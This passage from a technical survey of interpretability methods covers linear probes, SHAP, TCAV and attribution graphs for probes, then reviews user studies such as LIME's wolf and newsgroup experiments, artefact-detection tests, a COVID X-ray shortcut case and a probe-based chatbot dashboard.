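The three methods share one row for the linear probe because they give identical results there. Each multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the feature's strength and its average strength. Their agreement is not evidence that they are right, because in this case they reduce to the same formula.

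The same formula helps to explain why the attributions did not predict direction. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 and a strength of 0 in half of the reviews and 1 in the other half. Its attribution is −1 in the first half and +1 in the second, which averages to 0. In the experiment, the attributions would not cancel exactly, but the sign of their average could depend on which reviews were in each sample. A probe weight has the same sign for every review, so averaging doesn't cancel it out.

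Results for single reviews support this explanation. Xie and Al-Moubayed switched off individual features in 100 reviews, considering only those active in each review. For the linear probe, attributions for the single review matched the direction of the effect better than the averages did, but still weakly, with a correlation of 0.144 compared with −0.311.

Another reason to expect weak correlations is that the attributions explain the probe, while the measured effects are changes in GPT-2's choice of words. A probe can rely on features that GPT-2 doesn't use for that choice, so even a perfect explanation of the probe could disagree with the effects. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this comparison deliberately, because researchers want to know what matters to the language model. The results are evidence against using a probe's attributions to infer what matters to the model, but they don't show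 that SHAP explained the probe badly.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested edits whose effect on sentiment was known, either deleting the only sentiment word in a sentence or adding a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then checked whether the attributions identified the SAE features that had changed. The AUROC was 0.792 for insertions but only 0.520 for deletions, barely better than guessing. GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction in 77% of the deletions, so the deletions usually had an effect that the attributions did not locate. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features by amounts too small to detect individually.

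These results all come from one small model, one SAE, one layer and one task. When the main comparison was repeated with ten random samples of 20 features, no correlation was significant after correction for multiple tests. But averaged over those samples, the linear attributions' correlation with size was 0.264 and the probe weights' correlation with direction was 0.320, both close to the results for all 116 features.

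### TCAV

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, or TCAV, combines a probe with a gradient. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) developed it in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* to measure how much a concept such as "striped" matters to an image classifier's score for a class such as "zebra". A saliency map can highlight the zebra's body, but it doesn't give a score for stripes.

The user collects images of striped things and a set of random images, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations at one layer. The direction v at right angles to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. For each zebra image x, the software then computes how quickly the zebra score rises as the activations move in that direction:

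S(x) = (gradient of the score with respect to the activations) · v

The TCAV score is the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive. The concept did not have to be one of the classifier's own classes, and some experiments used only 30 images from a search engine. Kim and colleagues found that stripes mattered for zebras and the colour red for fire engines.

For the alarm, the score is 1 − h1, so its gradient with respect to (h1, h2) is (−1, 0) at every input. If the sensors vary independently, the direction for smoke is (−1, 0), which gives an S of 1, and the direction for light is (0, 1), which gives an S of 0. TCAV therefore distinguishes smoke, which the alarm uses, from light, which it only stores. A probe alone can't do this. TCAV can't distinguish smoke from heat, though, because both have the same direction in this layer.

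TCAV also avoids the saturation that made the alarm's saliency map blank, because it starts from h1's output and skips the ReLU that blocks the gradient. But h1 is already 0 whenever the alarm sounds at full strength. Moving further in the smoke direction would require a negative h1, which no input can produce. A positive S there can only describe movement in the opposite direction, where h1 rises and the alarm weakens.

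Any set of images will produce a direction, even a set that represents no concept. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier, typically 500 times with different random images, and accept a concept only if the average TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5. *α-TCAV* (2026) explains that scores near 1 indicate a mostly positive influence, near 0.5 a neutral one and near 0 a mostly negative one.

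The repetition matters because the TCAV score depends only on the sign of S at each input. With limited examples, the alarm's direction for light might be (−0.02, 1) in one run and (0.02, 1) in the next. S would be about 0.02 at every input in the first run and −0.02 in the second, so the TCAV score would change from 1 to 0. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) analyses this problem. Using more random examples makes S more stable, but the TCAV score can keep varying when S is zero for some inputs.

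Correlated concepts cause an error that repetition doesn't remove. In the alarm's past data, light always equals smoke, so the two concepts have the same labels and the same direction. A slightly regularised classifier gives a direction of roughly (−0.04, 1). S is then about 0.04 at every input, so light gets a TCAV score of 1 although the alarm ignores it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a general weakness, in which a concept's score includes the contributions of correlated concepts. It also notes that neighbouring layers of a network often give inconsistent scores for the same concept. Users supply their own examples, so one remedy for the alarm is to include cases with light but no smoke.

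### Explaining a probe's reading

An attribution can also explain a probe's output instead of the network's. Suppose the alarm's sensors vary independently and a smoke probe outputs 1 − h1. At (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the Shapley values for the probe's output are (1/2, 1/2, 0), so half of the "smoke" reading comes from heat. With the past data, the best smoke probe outputs h2 and its attribution is (0, 0, 1), so the whole reading comes from light. The attribution shows that this probe, though 100% accurate on the data, would fail if someone turned on a light without a fire.

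Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, trace such readings through a language model. They start from an existing technique, the *attribution graph*, which replaces some of the model's nonlinear parts with sparse features similar to those of an SAE. Researchers can then add up how much each feature contributes, through later layers, to the model's score for a particular next token. Palit and colleagues use the same procedure but trace contributions to the probe's score. In one example, a harassment report quotes a toxic message. The model may continue with the harmless word "removed", and a graph for that word doesn't directly explain how the model recognised the toxic quotation.

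They built both graphs for the same prompts and removed features that appeared in one graph, the other, or both. For Gemma-2-2B, the table gives the average probe score and the share of prompts whose next token changed.

| Features removed | Toxicity score | Token changed | Truthfulness score | Token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Those only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
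| Those only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| Those in both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

For toxicity, the features that produce the probe's reading are largely separate from those that determine the next word. The separation is weaker for truthfulness, where removing the shared features had by far the largest effect on the probe. It did not appear in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, where removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph left the probe's score unchanged. A feature that doesn't affect the next word may still affect later ones, as with pre-caching.

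The graphs also help identify what a probe has learned to detect. Two features in the first layer explained much of the toxicity score. One responded to insults about people's intelligence, and the other to strong expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for sentiment fired almost equally on positive and negative reviews, so it seemed to detect the type of text. One feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and none of the simple recall prompts, but it responded to comparisons such as "formal or casual". A "reasoning" probe may therefore depend partly on the form of the question. Palit and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs can't show anything that the sparse features omit or merge.

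A probe's weights alone are a poor guide to which features produce its reading, because a feature with a large weight contributes nothing while it is inactive. Tiwari and colleagues tested this with their truth probe by removing 16 SAE features, chosen in different ways. The table shows how often the model changed its answer.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.8% |
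| Largest gradients of the model's answer | 5.4% |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| High on both of those rankings | 12.1% |
| Largest contributions to the probe's output, counting activation | 17.6% |

The last method resembles gradient times input applied to the probe. It did almost as well as removing the probe's entire direction, which changed 18.1% of the answers. In this model and task, attributing the probe's output found features that affected behaviour much better than reading its weights did. Selecting features by large gradients alone did not find them, perhaps because some of the selected features were almost inactive or would have mattered only for changes that never occur.

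Researchers sometimes use gradients to decide where to probe. Barez and colleagues warn that this steers the search towards parts of the network that have large gradients but may have little causal importance. The search can also miss information that the network stores but doesn't use. In the alarm, the gradient with respect to h2 is zero at every input, so an auditor who probed only units with nonzero gradients would miss that the hidden layer records whether the light is on.

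## Whether attributions help people judge a model

An attribution can be faithful and still not help the person who reads it. For example, a heatmap may correctly mark a fox's ears without showing what about them mattered. Researchers have therefore tested whether attributions help people make decisions, find faults in a model or predict what it will do.

Most of this research concerns decisions. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 experiments in which people classified things, some with help from an AI system. In the main comparison, with 7,706 participants, one group saw only the system's prediction and the other also saw an explanation. The explanations improved accuracy by an average of 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If the standard deviation of people's accuracy were 10 percentage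 points, the average gain would be 0.9 percentage points.

The true gain may be smaller still. The average was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, such as those that didn't explain how they assigned people to groups. In studies with a low risk, it was 0.05, which is not statistically significant. The average for feature attributions alone was 0.11, which did not differ significantly from the averages for other types of explanation. People who received both a prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

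An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains information that the person lacks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two experiments with this in mind. All three kinds of explanation improved people's decisions about whether a text was deceptive. They hardly helped people judge whether a text was positive or negative, because they added little to what people could already see.

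Deciding well with a model's help is different from judging the model. Haag excluded experiments in which people predicted a model's output, and the best-known studies of people looking for faults used other designs.

### Wolves and newsgroups

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on a classifier that they had deliberately trained badly, using 20 photographs in which every wolf was in front of snow and no husky was. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, and the other two mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing explanations of these predictions.

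The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3 after they saw explanations, and the number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. But the study had no control group, so some of the change may have come from looking at the photographs twice or hearing the same questions again. The flaw was also easy to see, and 12 students had suspected it without any explanation.

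A second study used two classifiers that sorted posts from internet newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was trained on the original posts, which contained accidental clues. For example, the word "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" class. The other was trained on posts from which the researchers had removed many of these clues. The researchers then tested both classifiers on websites about the two subjects.

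| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup test posts | Accuracy on new websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

The worse of the two classifiers had the higher accuracy on the usual test. Crowd workers with no expertise in machine learning instead compared explanations of both classifiers on six posts, with up to six words highlighted in each. The task had four versions, each with 100 workers. The workers were good at identifying the better classifier in every version, and did best when they saw LIME explanations for a varied, representative selection of posts.

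All four versions included explanations, so the study can't show how well people would have done with only the posts and the predictions. The misleading words were also plainly unrelated to religion, which made them easier to spot than words with a plausible link to the subject would be.

Ribeiro and colleagues also asked crowd workers to mark words that the worse classifier should ignore, then retrained it without those words. After three rounds, which took about 11 minutes of work in total, the classifier was much more accurate on the websites. This improvement is stronger evidence of a practical benefit than a statement about trust, although here too every worker saw explanations.

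### Flaws that nobody suspects

Flaws are harder to find for people who don't know what kind to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained faulty models by adding an artefact, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the artefact to images it had assigned to other classes made it switch to the artefact's class more than 85% of the time.

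In their user study, 200 people assessed classifiers of dog breeds. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. They rated how likely they were to recommend a model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible artefacts and did not warn the other. The table gives the median ratings:

| What participants saw | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
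|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw any of the explanations gave the faulty model a median rating of 3 instead of 4, so they were more doubtful but didn't reject it. People shown influential training images were equally doubtful about the sound model, so their doubts had little to do with the flaw. Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores rejected the faulty model. TCAV can score the artefact separately, but only if somebody thinks to test for it.

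Attribution maps can also raise false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues took dog images that contained a tag and compared their SmoothGrad maps with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity was 0.76 for a faulty model and 0.73 for a sound one. A viewer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore easily conclude that the sound model relied on it. When the artefact was a blurred background, none of the attribution methods reliably revealed it, even to someone who knew about it.

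*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown artefacts. Its score measures how well an explanation method can detect them, but it could reflect differences too subtle for a person to notice.

### Predicting what the model will do

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict its output for a new input. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates, who gave 2,166 answers. In one version, the students studied examples of a neural network's predictions and guessed its output for new inputs. They then saw explanations of the original examples and guessed again. In the other version, they predicted the network's output for an edited input, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The researchers used examples that the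 network got wrong half of the time, so that students couldn't do well just by giving the correct label.

LIME raised the students' accuracy by 11.25 percentage points, with a margin of error of 8.8 points, on census records, where the network predicted whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars. Their average without explanations was about 71%. For film reviews, the gain was 0.99 points, with a margin of 9.6. The students answered the same questions twice, so practice may account for part of the improvement. However, four other types of explanation, tested in the same way, produced gains of only 0.3 to 5.3 points on the census records.

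One review illustrates why LIME could fail on text. The network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive. LIME picked out five words, each with a weight smaller than 0.04, while the constant in its formula was 0.91. A reader of this explanation would have no reason to expect that changing a few words would matter. But the prediction became negative when three of the five words, "bittersweet", "rich" and "human", were replaced with "teary", "vibrant" and "devoid". After the students had seen explanations from LIME or other methods, only 7 of their 13 answers about the changed review were right.

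*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger experiment with 1,150 people recruited online. Each person took part in only one condition, so practice in an earlier condition could not raise the scores for explanations. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's predictions, then predicted its answers for seven new images shown without explanations. One group never saw heatmaps, and another saw dummy heatmaps that marked visually striking areas regardless of the model.

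The experiment covered three tasks. In one, a model told huskies from wolves by the image background. In another, a model distinguished two plant families by their leaves, which is hard for non-experts. The third used a model that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of the group without heatmaps, so 1.20 means 20% more correct answers. Asterisks mark statistically significant improvements.

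| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dummy | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion (covering parts of the image) | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky and wolf model's output about 82% of the time, compared with 62% without heatmaps. This experiment had the control group that the earlier LIME study lacked, and it supports that study's result, although it didn't test LIME. The gains were smaller for leaves, and no method helped with foxes.

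Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps fail to help people with the fox task because they show where to look but not what to look for. They found that the maps helped less when the highlighted areas of the two classes looked more alike. This explanation is plausible, but it still needs a direct test because the three tasks also differ in other ways.

They also compared these results with the methods' scores on a deletion test, a common test of faithfulness. Methods with higher scores were not generally more useful, and some of those with the best scores helped people least. A developer who chooses a method by its deletion score may therefore choose one that teaches users little.

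### Trusting the explanation too much

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has helped them. Students in Hase and Bansal's study rated how well each explanation showed why the system made its prediction, on a scale from 1 to 7. LIME had the highest average rating for both kinds of data, 5.36 for census records and 4.78 for film reviews, although it clearly helped only with the census records. A student's rating also didn't predict whether that student would answer correctly. For reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 went with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points, so the study can't rule out a modest relationship.

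Data scientists can misread explanations too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues (2020) observed 11 data scientists and surveyed 197. The participants used SHAP or a tool for generalised additive models, which give each feature its own curve. They tended to trust the tools too much and misuse them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed. Users who trust a chart without understanding it may draw false conclusions even when the calculation is correct.

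### Shortcuts in COVID-19 X-ray models

Explanations have also helped researchers find flaws that nobody planted. Early in the pandemic, several groups reported AI systems that detected COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used explanation methods to examine such systems and found that they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. Text markings near the edge of an X-ray, for example, can differ between hospitals. If most of the positive images come from one hospital and most of the negative ones from another, a network can do well by learning to tell the hospitals apart.

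Besides using heatmaps, DeGrave and colleagues tested the systems on images from new hospitals. The systems failed, as one would expect if they had learned shortcuts. According to *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, the researchers also looked for shortcuts with generative adversarial networks, which can produce altered versions of images. They caution that testing on outside data isn't sufficient, because a system could pass the test and still rely on something medically irrelevant.

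*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* later checked the data directly, using networks each built to detect one kind of shortcut. They could separate positive from negative images by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but detected no such shortcuts in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This shows that COVIDx contained a shortcut, but not that any particular diagnostic system used it.

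The X-ray case had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Unlike most heatmap users, the researchers were also experts and had reason to be suspicious, because the way the training data had been collected made shortcuts likely.

### Showing people what a probe detects

No controlled experiment seems to have tested whether a probe's readings help people judge a model. The TCAV part of Adebayo and colleagues' study comes closest, because TCAV also trains a linear classifier on activations. But TCAV scores measure how a concept affects a class, while a probe's reading indicates what the activations contain for one input.

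In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on a Llama 2 chatbot to predict the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and showed users the predictions next to the conversation. Users could also change a prediction, which altered the chatbot's activations and then its answers. Nineteen people, most with a background in science or technology, tried the dashboard while asking for advice on clothes, travel and exercise.

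After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's readings of users' age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Even a wrong reading could help users understand the chatbot. When the dashboard classified one man as a woman, the chatbot was suggesting dresses to him. Nearly half of the participants noticed biased answers, often by changing a reading and comparing the results. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to "low", and received an eight-day itinerary, a test he could not have run on a display without controls.

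Ten participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly. An accurate description may be a poor guide to whether the chatbot deserves trust, since it can infer a user's age correctly and still give bad advice. Chen and colleagues gave participants questionnaires after they used the plain chatbot and the dashboard with controls, but not after they used the version that only displayed readings. They asked about experience and trust, and did not test whether participants got better at predicting the chatbot's answers or recognising its mistakes.
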